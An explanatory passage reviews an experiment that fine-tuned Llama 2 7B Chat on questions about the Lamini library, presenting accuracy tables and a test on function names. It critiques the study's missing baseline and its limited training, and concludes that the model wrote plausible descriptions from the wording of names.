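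| Questions | Correct | Correct, with extra details | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 43.9% | 37.8% | 18.4% |
| 38 questions that each combine two test questions | 47.4% | 28.9% | 23.7% |

The first row probably overstates the model's knowledge, because most test questions closely resembled training questions. The model's answers were also nearly twice as long as the reference answers, and GPT-4 was not asked to check whether the extra details were true. Some answers counted as correct may therefore contain false claims. Other errors were plain, such as when the model said that Lamini could process audio and video and described how, while the reference answer said that the library wasn't designed for video.

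These error rates can't show that fine-tuning increased fabrication, because Porwal and colleagues give no scores for Llama 2 7B Chat before fine-tuning. Without it, the model might well have answered more of the Lamini questions wrongly. The researchers also didn't train a second model on the same number of familiar facts. The model dates from 2023, the dataset is small, and none of the tests measured whether fine-tuning made the model worse at answering questions about other software.

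The more informative test used 39 names of functions and parameters in the library. The researchers divided them into 23 whose purpose is easy to guess, such as "add_data", and 16 less obvious ones, such as "test_cache". They then tested the model on each name with increasingly hard tasks, moving to the next task only if the model passed.

| Task | Easily guessed names (23) | Less obvious names (16) |
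|---|---|---|
| Describe what the name does | 20 passed | 3 passed |
| Give the name that fits a described task | 9 passed | 0 passed |
| Pick the name from five similar ones | 1 passed | – |

The model could describe most of the functions whose names indicated their purpose, but very few of the others. In the last task, it got one of the nine names right, while random guessing would have got about two. It had apparently learned to write plausible descriptions from the words in a name without learning the names. Mo and colleagues found the same reliance on names in models that described invented drugs based on the endings of their names.

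Four passes through a small dataset, with about 1% of the weights trainable, may have been too little training for Llama 2 to memorise the Lamini functions. In the 2024 experiment, unfamiliar facts did most of their harm after the model had learned them. If Llama 2 learned as few of the functions as these results suggest, its older knowledge of programming may have survived largely intact. Testing it on familiar libraries before and after fine-tuning would show whether it did.
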